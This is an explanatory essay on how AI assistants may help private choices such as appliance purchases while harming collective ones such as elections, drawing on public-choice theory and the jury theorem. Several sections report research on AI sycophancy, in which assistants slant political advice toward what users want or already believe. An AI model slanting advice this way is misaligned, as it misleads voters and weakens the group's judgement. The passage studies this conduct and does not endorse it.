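# Why AI assistance might improve private decisions yet degrade collective ones

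## The claim and the distinction behind it

AI assistants are systems built on language models that answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks for a user. People consult them about purchases, illnesses and investments, and increasingly about candidates and ballot measures. Some writers on AI suspect that assistants will be less useful in politics than in shopping. A shopper who chooses badly bears the consequences and usually notices them, while a voter who chooses badly shares them with everyone else and rarely learns of the mistake. On this view, assistants should improve *private decisions*, whose results mainly affect the person making them, but do little for *collective decisions*, such as elections, which combine many people's inputs and bind all of them. A stronger version holds that assistants will make collective decisions worse.

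### One assistant, two decisions

Suppose a homeowner in Oakland, California, spends an evening in May 2026 with an AI assistant. Their washing machine has broken, so they ask which of several models to buy, read a comparison of running costs and repair records, and order one. They then open their ballot for the June primary. It includes Measure A, which would extend a $48 annual tax on each parcel of land for another nine years to fund the local community colleges. The homeowner has never thought about the colleges' finances and asks the assistant how to vote.

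The washing machine example is invented, but the ballot measure was real. In *Use AI This Election*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reproduced the advice about the measure that he got from Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, after describing himself as a centrist liberal wary of government overreach. Claude weighed the small cost against the colleges' record. Their accreditor had put them on probation in 2020, the district had gone through four chancellors between 2019 and 2023, and a flooring company with a contract there had supplied about half the money behind the Yes campaign. Claude's conclusion was a "weak lean: yes".

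Other voters have done the same. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), Rikki Powers of Baltimore photographed a primary ballot and asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate. Powers finished in an hour, compared with "probably 20 hours" of research for the previous election. Politics still made up only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, roughly the same share as home furnishing, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*.

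The homeowner may get equally good advice on both choices, but their personal consequences are very different. The owner of a bad washing machine has to pay for repairs and deal with wet floors. A wrong decision on Measure A, whether to pass it or reject it, affects people across the district, who include the owners of roughly 170,000 parcels ($8 million a year at $48 each) and the students who would lose courses. The homeowner cares about the result, but a single ballot almost never decides it, so voting carefully is very unlikely to change whether he or she owes the $48. *Stakes* here means what the chooser personally gains or loses by being right or wrong, and a voter's stakes are tiny even when the outcome is important. Economists call the resulting lack of effort rational ignorance.

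*Feedback* is information that shows people, after a decision, whether they chose well. A buyer whose machine leaks gets it within weeks. Law & Liberty's *Comparing Voters and Consumers* uses voters' lack of feedback to answer the objection that most people have never heard of rational ignorance and so can't be acting on it. Car buyers who skip the research sometimes end up with a bad car and warn their friends. No parent tells a child voting for the first time that the wrong candidate won the last election because the parent hadn't done the research. Voters therefore behave as if they knew how little their vote counts, without having worked it out. The argument is plausible, but the essay offers no data for it.

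The advice Alexander received on Measure A contains an example. It presented abstaining as a coherent option and wrongly stated that, under the two-thirds rule, an abstention "raises the bar" for the measure. The measure needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so an abstention does not change the threshold. Alexander reproduced the passage without comment, and a reader who acted on it would have no occasion to discover the error.

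The two choices also take effect differently. The shop ships the machine as soon as the homeowner pays, but the vote has no effect until officials add it to the others. One voter's error may therefore cancel another's, or add to it if many voters have made the same mistake.

### What counts as a good decision

*Decision quality* is how well a choice serves the chooser's own considered aims, given the facts. For a group, it is how well the outcome serves its members. Nearly everyone who buys a washing machine has the same simple aims of clean clothes, low bills and no repairs, so a consumer magazine can test how well each machine meets them.

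A vote is harder to score because only part of the question is factual. A researcher can mark a voter right or wrong on whether Measure A raises the tax or merely continues it. But a retired owner and a nineteen-year-old student can both know all the facts and still disagree about whether $48 a year is a fair price for cheap college courses. The political economist Andy Hall argues in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) that AI could make voters and governments much smarter, but he concedes that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo".

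One way around the difficulty is to ask whether people vote as they would with full information. That standard respects each voter's aims, but nobody can observe the fully informed vote, and in practice users rely on their own impressions. Alexander graded Claude's recommendations in ten races he found difficult by how close they came to his final choices, and gave five As, three Bs and two Cs. When he then asked it to ignore his politics, it proposed four changes, and he preferred three of them to its original picks. So the grades depended heavily on how he had described himself in the prompt, and he could not use them to detect a mistake that he and the assistant shared. Robert Siebelink, a Californian who filled out his ballot with Claude in under half an hour, called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done" in the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted.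 Chris Johnson of Atlanta, who had used ChatGPT, was "not sure that everything was correct". Neither could check the advice as directly as one can check a washing machine by turning it on.

Even if we could measure individual votes perfectly, we still wouldn't know how good the result was for the group. An assistant could help every voter in Oakland vote more closely in line with their own interests, and the district could still adopt a policy that serves its members badly overall.

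Many decisions fall between buying an appliance and voting. Vaccination protects both the person who gets it and the people nearby, but someone who stays healthy cannot tell whether the vaccine was the reason. Parents choose a school for a child who lives with the result for years, and when enough parents make the same choice, the schools themselves change. Where the law requires a unanimous verdict, one juror can block it, yet the consequences fall on the defendant, and jurors seldom learn whether they were right. Investors bear their own gains and losses but get poor feedback, since a foolish portfolio can do well for a decade. Stakes, influence and feedback usually go together but can vary separately, so an experiment that raises people's stakes tests only one of the differences between shopping and voting.

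### Three claims and what would support them

The suspicion about AI assistants bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

Randomised trials can directly test the claim that AI assistance improves private decisions. Researchers give some people an assistant, leave others with whatever they normally use, and compare both groups' choices with a known best answer or with later results. The result depends heavily on what the second group uses, because an assistant that beats guesswork may not beat a search engine. It also depends on when the trial is run. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said in 2026 that only a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead of an assistant.

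*Collective decisions fail to improve.* A trial that finds no effect may have been too small, so supporting this claim would require trials large enough to detect a worthwhile gain in what voters know or in how well groups choose. It would also require records of whether voters consult assistants at all. A milder claim, that collective decisions improve but by less than private ones, would fit the same reasoning about stakes and feedback.

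To support the claim that collective decisions get worse, a study must show that voters or groups with assistants do worse than they would have without them. Low stakes and missing feedback cannot produce that result alone. A voter with no reason to check an assistant's answer had no reason to check a yard sign or a party label either. If the assistant is more accurate than what it replaces, even careless reliance on it is an improvement. Alexander argues this from his own case, saying that without an hour or two to spare, he would trust Claude's endorsement over a party-line vote or a newspaper's recommendation. He adds that people who never did any research may start, now that it takes so little time.

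AI assistance would do harm only if it were worse than the sources it replaces or the effort it displaces, which could happen in at least five ways. Weak incentives could lead voters to stop doing the reading they used to do and to accept answers they would have checked if their own money were at risk. Agreeable assistants could tell users what they want to hear, and *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that even users who recognize the bias learn less, because the advice responds less to the facts. Outside persuaders could reach voters through assistants, either by running their own chatbots or by publishing material in the formats that chatbots pick up most readily. Shared errors could move many votes the same way, as might happen in Japan, where Free Systems found models steering left-wing voters to the Communist Party, apparently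 because the models could read the party's website more easily than the newspapers. Assistants could also serve one user at others' expense, for example by helping every homeowner on a street file an expert objection to housing that the town needs.

Most of these dangers have a corresponding potential benefit. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues pair machine-made misinformation with automated fact-checking, and the risk of deeper polarisation with tools that help opponents find common ground.

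*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a slower kind of damage, using a mathematical model of learning rather than voting. In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs to understand how bonds and shares work, which is general knowledge that a community can share, and also needs to know his or her own plans and tolerance for risk. People who make the effort to learn pick up both together, and a little of what they learn adds to the community's general knowledge, a benefit to others that they do not take into account. An assistant that gives accurate personal recommendations improves each user's decisions today but removes much of the reason to make that effort, so general knowledge shrinks. If people cut their effort readily enough, and the recommendations are accurate enough, general knowledge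 in the model eventually disappears.

The model doesn't rely on anyone being biased or foolish, so it complements accounts that blame voters' psychology. It also makes the distinction between private and collective decisions less sharp, because investors need the shared stock of knowledge too, and their own choices can suffer in the long run. The model has to assume how much people cut back their learning, which is an empirical question.

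### The idea in writing on AI

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, drew a similar contrast in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Shulman argued that there is little demand for a source of information that openly promises to lie, and that even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth". Yet people tend to choose news outlets that confirm their views, and many of those who follow politics most closely do so because they enjoy seeing their own side proved right. Shulman suggested that some users will treat their politics or religion as beyond question, notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's commitment to it, and ask an assistant to help them keep believing. That assistant would have to reason differently about those subjects than about practical questions such as whether a piece of code will run.

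Shulman's example fits an explanation based on stakes and feedback, though Shulman did not use those terms. A programmer finds out within seconds that code has failed, but nothing comparable corrects political beliefs.

Shulman nonetheless expected politics to gain. He thought AI would make matters either much better or much worse, and his best guess was "hugely in favour of improved epistemology", meaning better ways of forming beliefs. Politics and policy even seemed to him to have the most to gain, because most people put so little effort into them now. If just 5% of voters took honest forecasts seriously and switched sides accordingly, politicians would have to respond. But people, or experts they trust, would need to be able to verify that an assistant is honest, which is a demanding condition. Shulman imagined computer scientists of the left and the right each training their own systems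 and finding that the answers agree. He was conjecturing about systems far beyond those of 2024, and his evidence about what users want came from the news business, where readers cannot ask a newspaper to justify its claims.

Lukas Finnveden credits Shulman with many of the ideas in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), so their views are not independent. Finnveden lists three ways AI could help people reach true beliefs. People could trust an AI system's motives more than a human expert's, thorough investigations would take little effort, and researchers could test a system on questions whose answers it had never seen. He also lists three risks, which are superhuman persuasion, assistants that filter out whatever might change a user's mind, and weaker rewards for being right.

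That last item extends the voter's problem to everyone else. Finnveden argues that, until now, people and groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If they hand their decisions to capable AI systems, their own beliefs can become less accurate without reducing their influence. A shopper whose assistant picks the washing machine can be wrong about washing machines and still get a good one. Finnveden is unsure how much the need for accuracy has mattered, but finds it hard to rule out that it mattered a good deal.

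He worries most about questions that lack an objective standard, such as ethical ones, because someone who has reasoned badly about them may also have lost the judgement needed to notice. His remedy is to seek agreement on an AI method before people know which side of a controversy it will favour. They may agree to trust it at that point, but once they know, those who dislike the answer have a reason to call the method unreliable.

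## What voters and shoppers gain from being right

Public choice, the branch of economics that explains politics by what each participant stands to gain, explained the difference between voters and shoppers long before AI assistants existed. The explanation goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who published *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* and the book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* in 1957. In a passage of the book that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, Downs describes the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". A voter enjoys good government without knowing anything if everyone else is well informed, and one diligent voter can't make up for everyone else being badly informed. So each voter leaves the reading to the others, and few people do enough of it to discover their own true views. Downs concluded that the election therefore does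 not reflect the real consent of the governed.

### The arithmetic of rational ignorance

The argument rests on a rule that applies to shoppers as well: people seek information when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. For a voter, research pays if

p × G × q > C

where p is the *pivotal probability*, the chance that one vote changes the result, G is what the voter gains from the better result, q is how much the research raises the chance of picking the better side, and C is the cost of the research. *Rational ignorance* means not acquiring information because it fails this test.

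Suppose that p is 1 in 10 million and that the better result would leave the voter $1,000 better off. Suppose also that q is 1, the most favorable case for research, in which the voter would certainly choose wrongly without it and rightly with it. The research is then worth $1,000 divided by 10 million, or a hundredth of a cent. If the voter values their time at $20 an hour, that covers about two hundredths of a second. An hour of research would cost 200,000 times what it is worth. With an assistant that cuts the hour to a minute and a half, the research would cost 50 cents, which is still 5,000 times what it is worth.

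A shopper's choice always takes effect, so p is 1. If the better washing machine is worth $100 more to its owner, an hour's research was already worthwhile without the assistant, which only saves $19.50 of effort. The assistant changes behaviour more on smaller purchases. Finding a toaster that is $10 better isn't worth $20 of the shopper's time, but it is worth 50 cents of it.

In local elections each vote is more likely to decide the result, but voters usually have less to gain. Measure A would cost the Oakland homeowner $432 over nine years. Even if the chance of deciding the result were as high as 1 in 10,000, getting the vote right would be worth about four cents to someone who cared only about the tax.

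The $20 figure is reasonable. The philosopher Adam Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, lists what a well-informed voter needs to know, including the candidates' platforms, the likely effects of their policies and who was responsible for past results. Downs also counted the work of analysing and weighing this information. Assistants can do much of that work too, so a steep fall in cost is realistic. The cost fell by a factor of 20 for Rikki Powers, the voter in Baltimore, while the example assumes a factor of 40.

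Downs's rule also fits voter ignorance in close elections, when each vote is more likely to decide the result. Ilya Somin, a law professor who has written about political ignorance since the 1990s, argued in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that extensive ignorance persisted in the extremely close presidential election of 2000. This may be because even if closeness made a vote 100 times more likely to decide the result, being right would still be worth only a penny. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint on AI and online information, similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is widely used.

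### Voting for other people's sake

The same arithmetic makes voting look like a waste of time, not just researching how to vote. Yet more than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan explain this by altruism, suggesting that voters may be thinking of what the result will do for everyone. Gibbons counts their work among the challenges to the standard account.

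Suppose a voter values a stranger's gain at one ten-thousandth of their own, and so would give up ten cents to bring a stranger $1,000. If the better election result brings $1,000 each to 300 million people, the total is $300 billion, which even this modestly generous voter values at $30 million. A 1 in 10 million chance of securing that result is worth $3 to them. That still doesn't justify $20 worth of research, but it does justify 50 cents' worth, so for this voter the assistant does make research worthwhile.

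Altruism also makes the size of the electorate matter much less. Very roughly, doubling the number of voters halves the chance that any one of them is decisive but doubles the number of people who benefit, so an altruistic voter's expected gain stays the same. A selfish voter's expected gain roughly halves, because the benefit to that voter doesn't grow with the electorate.

The $3 estimate is fragile, though, because it assumes that research turns a certain mistake into a certain success. If research raises the chance of choosing correctly by less than one in six, it is worth less than 50 cents. The estimate depends just as much on the odds of casting the deciding vote. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Flawed Attack on "Libertarian Elitism" About Voter Ignorance*, Somin puts those odds at about 1 in 60 million for a US presidential election, which reduces the $3 to 50 cents. And few policies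 benefit everybody. If half the population gained $1,000 and the other half lost $900, the net benefit would be a twentieth as large and being right would be worth 15 cents.

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman, whose argument Gibbons finds persuasive, object that voting makes sense only for the few people who already know enough to do it well. Gibbons infers that even if voting is worthwhile for everyone else, becoming informed takes them too much time and effort. That inference depends on how much time and effort it takes to get information, which an assistant changes. The altruism theory gives more reason than any other position in this debate to expect that assistants will improve voting.

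### Expressive voting and comfortable beliefs

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky explained voting differently. In their theory of *expressive voting*, people vote to show who they are or what they value, much as fans cheer at a match without expecting to affect the score. Suppose a voter gets $1 worth of satisfaction from supporting a tariff that would cost them $1,000. If their vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected cost of voting for the tariff is a hundredth of a cent. If they had to buy the tariff in a shop, it would cost them the full $1,000, and they probably wouldn't buy it. An assistant can tell expressive voters which candidate best represents their values, but it gives them no new reason to care what the candidate's policies would do.

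The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that voters are more sincere than this. His voter believes in the tariff, whereas Geoffrey Brennan and Lomasky's may suspect that it is harmful and support it anyway as a gesture. Pomona College's *Rational Irrationality* (2024), a course summary of a chapter from Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, presents the chapter as a reply to an objection: if people are not irrational in general, why would they become irrational when they vote? Caplan answers that a false political belief does the believer practically no harm and can even be beneficial, whereas people have an incentive to avoid false beliefs when they decide what to buy or where to work. He calls this *rational irrationality*.

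Making information easier to get helps with ignorance much more than with irrationality of this kind. A rationally ignorant voter would like to know the truth about the tariff and is put off only by the effort, so reducing the effort enough should work. But suppose that believing in the tariff gives the voter $5 worth of comfort, perhaps because it fits a flattering story about their country or because their friends believe it too. Learning the truth would take away that comfort and gain them only a hundredth of a cent, so they would decline the information even if getting it took no effort. Gibbons cites research by Frimer, Skitka and Motyl in which people gave up a chance to win money to avoid information that clashed with their politics.

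Altruism should help here too, but only if voters suspect that they are wrong. A voter for whom being right is worth $3 then has a reason to give up any doubtful belief whose comfort is worth less than that. Someone who is sure that the tariff makes everyone richer sees no need for research, and the more they care about strangers, the more eagerly they will vote for it.

Assistants also make it easier to defend a belief. A supporter of the tariff will sometimes have doubts, or friends who ask for reasons. Finding good-sounding reasons used to take reading or a talent for argument. An assistant can produce five in a few seconds, along with answers to the obvious objections. A shopper could ask for similar arguments for a favourite brand, but a bad washing machine will still leak. Somin and the economist Tyler Cowen trace much political misinformation to a demand for this kind of support, which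 existed before chatbots did.

### Advice that bends towards the user

Users can get a comforting answer without asking for one. Egorov and Sonin model an AI that knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's welfare, such as whether a tax will rescue the local colleges. The AI aims both to be accurate and to raise the user's perceived welfare, meaning how well off the user feels after hearing the advice, whether or not the facts justify the feeling. The second aim can represent the effect of training a model on users' approval. It pulls the advice towards whatever the user would like to be true.

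A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of this. Suppose a voter would like the tax to work, and that it is equally likely to work or fail. An AI that aims only for accuracy always gives the right answer. Suppose another AI says "it will work" whenever that is true, and also in 60% of the cases where it is false. In 100 cases, it says "it will work" 80 times and is right in 50 of them. A user who knows how often the AI does this can work out that the welcome answer has a 62.5% chance of being right. This user is not too optimistic on average, but learns far less than they would from honest answers.

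A trusting user fares worse, becoming convinced in 80% of cases that the tax will work, although it works in only half. A voter who wants the tax to fail gets advice slanted just as far the other way. When the tax would fail, the AI always tells the trusting opponent so, but more often than not it tells the trusting supporter that the tax will work. They then disagree about a fact because they wanted different outcomes. In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please make this mistake, which leads to polarisation and radicalisation.

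Understanding the AI only partly protects users, because greater sophistication can help them interpret its messages but also make the messages worse. Job references may be a parallel, because once employers discount praise, a referee has to gush to convey ordinary approval. Knowing the subject helps more. In the model, better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, so the voters who know least get the worst help.

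Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion is milder in an echo chamber, where people already believe what they want to be true, and has the largest consequences when preferences and prior beliefs diverge. Presumably this is because someone who hopes the tax will work, and already expects it to, has little comfort left to gain from a slanted answer. Someone who hopes it will work but has read enough to doubt it has much more to gain, and the AI may talk them out of a well-founded doubt. Accurate information also seems most likely to change the votes of these torn voters.

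This affects how researchers should look for the problem. *AI Pandering*, a preprint on chatbots' political conversations, reports that chatbots are most accommodating to personas with extreme views. If people with extreme views mostly believe what they want to believe, the most visible flattery may not be the most harmful. Egorov and Sonin propose varying a user's stated preferences and beliefs separately. For example, one user might hope the tax works but doubt it, while another fears that it works and expects it to. Comparing the answers can show how much the AI's advice depends on the facts, even though researchers can't change whether the tax would work.

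How far apart users end up depends on what they expect from the AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) uses a simpler model in which the AI shifts its answer in the direction the user already leans. Suppose two users estimate some quantity at 10 and −10, and the AI's evidence points to 0, but it tells them 4 and −4. Both give the AI's evidence half the weight in their final estimate. If they expect the shift, they subtract it and finish at 5 and −5. If they don't, they finish at 7 and −7, which is too far apart but still closer than where they started. The advice would drive them further apart only if the unexpected shift were larger than 10, half the original gap. Users can correct for a shift they expect, but in Egorov and Sonin's model the AI's message leaves out information that users cannot recover.

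Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, with 1,510 Americans in March 2026, supports the milder picture. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for participants' initial leanings than against them. Even so, participants with opposite leanings made more similar choices with the chatbot than without one. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect but did not reverse it. However, few of the 30 tasks were political, and most paid bonuses that depended on the choice. In the voting task, participants could pay 30 cents to vote for a policy worth $2 to them, alongside two computerised voters who chose at random. This was much more like shopping than voting in a national election, because a participant's vote had a one in two chance of changing the result and was therefore worth a dollar on average.

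Agreeable answers can also arise from the way users check them. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) assume that nobody rewards agreement. A company wants its model to look as reliable on the user's question as it is on the tasks in its advertising. A more reliable model has better evidence, so its answers tend to differ more from what the user already thought. If users check every answer equally often, the company therefore does best by having a weaker model push its answers away from the user's beliefs. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, because users check answers close to their beliefs less often.

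For voters, this model makes different predictions under the two theories. A voter who is merely ignorant rarely checks anything and should get exaggerated answers, while one who is protecting a favourite belief checks only what contradicts it and should get sycophantic ones. The advice depends on what users already think, rather than on what they would like to be true, as in Egorov and Sonin's model. Beliefs and wishes coincide for a partisan who already believes what they want to be true, but they pull in opposite directions for a voter who hopes the tax will work but doubts it.

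### Ignorance that people do not know they have

All these arguments assume that voters somehow respond to what information is worth to them. Some critics, including Jeffrey Friedman, object that people cannot be acting on odds they have never thought about. According to Gibbons, these critics point out that most people who decline to register do not give the futility of a single vote as their reason. They see political ignorance as largely *radical*, meaning that people don't know what they are missing and never decided to miss it.

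This would not have troubled Downs, who thought theories should be judged by their predictions, even if their assumptions were unrealistic. Gibbons offers a reply for readers who also want the psychology to be realistic. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan, and looks no further because politics is stressful or dull, has chosen ignorance without calculating any odds. The same person has probably never heard of the philosophical literature on property rights, and so has not chosen to ignore it. People may also respond to incentives unconsciously, so their ignorance can be both rational and radical. Gibbons suggests that rational ignorance mostly concerns basic facts and radical ignorance more obscure ones, but treats the proportions as an open empirical question.

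Assistants reduce the effort of finding an answer, which helps people who have a question but were avoiding that effort. Less effort alone does nothing for people to whom the question never occurs, who do not "know precisely what it is they would benefit by knowing", as Paul Gunn puts it in a 
passage Gibbons quotes. But unlike a library, an assistant can help people who don't know what to look up. A voter who photographs a ballot and asks for a summary can learn that a college was on probation without having known that colleges have accreditors. This makes radical ignorance easier to cure than its theorists supposed, at least among people who consult an assistant.

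Gibbons thinks the complexity of the information matters more than the type of ignorance, and that incentives will have the least effect on the hardest subjects. Assistants are good at simplifying hard subjects, but the user cannot judge what the simplification left out.

Somin argues, and Gibbons agrees, that voters who rely on shortcuts, such as a party label or the endorsement of a group they trust, still have to work to find out which ones are reliable. This answers an older defence of voters, which holds that they can manage with such shortcuts. An assistant is a new shortcut with the same weakness, since a voter who won't spend a minute and a half on a ballot measure is unlikely to spend an afternoon comparing the accuracy of rival assistants. Shoppers and programmers may do some of that work for voters. They notice when an assistant gives bad advice about appliances or code, and they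 can switch to another, which gives companies a reason to make assistants accurate. It is uncertain how much of that accuracy carries over to politics. Cheng and Reshidi point out that a user with a question about law or taxes can learn very little from an assistant's high score in mathematics.

Henry Farrell, Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg offer a different defence, to which Somin replies in The Volokh Conspiracy. They accept that voter ignorance is a serious problem, which simple shortcuts and the cancelling of errors often can't solve. But they accuse Caplan, Jason Brennan and other libertarians of elitism, point out that experts have biases too, and argue that better-designed democratic institutions could greatly reduce the harm. They cite psychological research suggesting that individual bias need not ruin a group's reasoning if its members test one another's arguments under the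 right conditions.

Somin answers the point about experts by citing research by Caplan and others, in which experts and the public still disagree widely after controlling for ideology, party, income, race and gender. That suggests that knowledge changes people's views, although such controls cannot remove a bias that comes with the expertise itself. Somin also objects to reform on grounds of scale. Participants in experiments sometimes change their minds when researchers give them new evidence, but governments act on a vast range of issues, and voters outside the laboratory rarely look for opposing views.

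The first half of this objection applies less to an assistant than the second. An assistant can discuss nearly anything on a ballot, but users hear the other side's case only if the assistant raises it or they ask. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants' choices converged more when the chatbot voiced a larger share of opposing arguments. This is a correlation, but it fits Farrell and his colleagues' emphasis on disagreement and suggests that how readily an assistant argues back may matter more to voters than its price.

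### Voting with one's feet

Somin's preferred remedy is to change the decisions people face without trying to change the people themselves. People "vote with their feet" when they choose which government to live under by moving, or when they make a choice in the market that government would otherwise have made for them. Such choices nearly always take effect for the person who makes them, and Somin argues that this makes foot voters better informed and less biased than ballot-box voters. To give people more of these choices, he would shrink government, move many of its functions to states and localities, end zoning rules that keep newcomers out, and lower the barriers to international migration.

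In Downs's rule, foot voting raises p, the chance that a person's choice decides the outcome, from one in many millions to nearly 1. A family choosing between two cities, one of which would leave it $1,000 a year better off, has good reason to spend an evening with an assistant comparing taxes, schools and commutes. If assistants improve private decisions more than collective ones, they strengthen the case for foot voting, because they help people choose where to live but do little to improve how they vote.

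But the Oakland homeowner will not sell their house to escape a $48 tax, so being able to leave gives them no reason to study Measure A. A tenant with a portable job can move more easily than someone who runs a local shop or cares for a sick parent. Nobody can avoid a national war or a warming climate by moving to the next county. People who leave a badly run city may also take away tax revenue that those who stay depend on, so a good private decision can make a collective problem worse.

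People who move also get poorer feedback than shoppers. They choose policies, jobs, neighbours and weather all at once, so a family that is happier in its new city may never learn how much of the improvement is due to the government.

In a democracy, opening up housing and borders would also require the consent of the same voters whose ignorance is supposed to make those reforms necessary. Somin does not claim that foot voting would solve the whole problem. He has also suggested, "to little avail", that governments pay voters to learn more. Like the experiments that pay participants for accurate answers, this would give people a private reason to be right, without requiring anyone to move.

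## When many people rely on similar assistants

In a vote count, mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Mistakes that tend to occur together, for instance because people consulted the same source, are called *correlated errors* and do not cancel out. An assistant can therefore make the electorate less accurate even if it makes every voter more accurate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

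The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic jury theorem in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann set out its premises in *Jury Theorems*. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, r, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that one voter's mistake gives no clue to whether another is mistaken. Under these premises, larger groups are more likely to be right, and very large ones are almost certain to be.

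Suppose 101 voters decide by majority whether to adopt a tax meant to rescue the local colleges. Each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether it will work. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. Summing this for every k from 51 to 101 gives the majority about a 98% chance of being right.

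Now suppose they all follow the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But they are now all right or all wrong together, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. The group's risk of a wrong decision rises from 2% to 20%, because one fairly good answer has replaced 101 judgements that were individually weaker but more accurate when combined.

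A minority of followers can cause most of this damage. If 10 people follow the assistant and the other 91 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 96% of the time. With 30 followers, it is right about 81% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, all 30 vote wrongly, so 51 of the other 71 would have to be right to outvote them, and on average only about 43 are.

In a very large electorate, the change is abrupt. If a share f of voters follows a mistaken assistant and a share r of the others vote correctly, correct votes make up (1 − f) × r of the total, which is a majority only if f is below 1 − 1/(2r). With r at 0.6, the limit is about 17%. Better-informed electorates can tolerate more followers, up to a third if r is 0.75. Below the limit, the other voters almost always outvote the followers when the assistant is wrong, but above it the electorate is wrong whenever the assistant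 is, and adding more voters doesn't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this limit from older work on opinion leaders, but it applies equally well to an assistant.

The same assistant clearly helps when 101 people make separate private decisions. If each person is choosing a washing machine, the average number of good choices rises from about 61 to about 81. A bad recommendation may lead all 101 to buy the wrong machine, but one person's mistake can't overrule another's good choice.

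A little AI influence can even help a group. *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, models panels whose members first form their own view and then, with some probability, copy an AI's answer. In their example, 50 people choose among three options, and each is 30 percentage points more likely to favour the correct option than either wrong one. The AI is right 80% of the time. Without it, the panel is guaranteed to choose correctly at least 78.9% of the time. That guarantee rises to 82.7% if each member has a 5% chance of copying the AI, but at a 15% chance, their formula gives only about 78%. These are minimums, so the actual success rate could be higher and could peak at a different level of copying.

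The voting rule matters too, because requiring a supermajority is a safeguard only if the voters could disagree. Measure A in Oakland needed two-thirds of the vote. With 101 independent voters who are right 60% of the time, a harmful tax would practically never get the necessary 68 votes, but a good tax would get them only about 8% of the time. If everyone followed the assistant, good taxes would pass 80% of the time and harmful ones 20%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) similarly proves that unanimity, the strictest rule, gives less protection against bad proposals when voters' errors are correlated.

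### When voters share a mistake

The theorem reverses when each voter is wrong more often than right. If the 101 voters share a *systematic error*, a mistake that many people make in the same direction, and each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Strnad (2025) notes in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and that a very large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. If everyone follows an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from 16% to 80%.

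| Voters who follow the assistant | Majority right, if the others are right 60% of the time | Majority right, if the others are right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 16% |
| 10 | 96% | 43% |
| 30 | 81% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Caplan's theory of rational irrationality is therefore an argument for a shared assistant if many voters find the same beliefs comfortable. In principle, even an assistant that is right only 30% of the time would nearly double the majority's chance of being right, although it would make each of these voters less accurate than before.

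Real electorates face both kinds of question. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on some questions and 45% of the time on the rest, where they share a systematic error, while the assistant is right 80% of the time on both. If everyone relies on the assistant, the group will be right more often overall as long as voters share a systematic error on more than about 22% of questions. Caplan would probably say that they do so on a much larger share of economic questions, while a defender of voters would put the share lower.

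Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to doubt that people stay systematically wrong. Anyone who discovers that they are usually wrong can do better by reversing their judgements. But the argument holds only if people discover their errors, and voters rarely do.

The reversed example also assumes that the assistant doesn't share the voters' error. Assistants learn from human writing, so they may be least accurate on the questions that most people get wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a hint of this in forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters leaned too far towards "yes" or "no" on much the same subjects as language models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. However, the comparison used only five subject categories, and the match disappeared in the smaller set of questions that Metaculus resolved after the launch.

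Voters must also accept the correction. In *Effective but untrustworthy*, Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa asked 512 people in Japan to judge whether dark tiles covered more than half of an image. Most participants tended to overestimate the dark area. An AI with a moderate opposite bias almost exactly cancelled this out, although an unbiased AI produced slightly more correct answers on the hardest images (76% against 74%). But participants tended to trust an AI more if it shared their bias. They had no political reason to care about tiles, so this preference may well be stronger on questions they care about.

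### How independent voters are already

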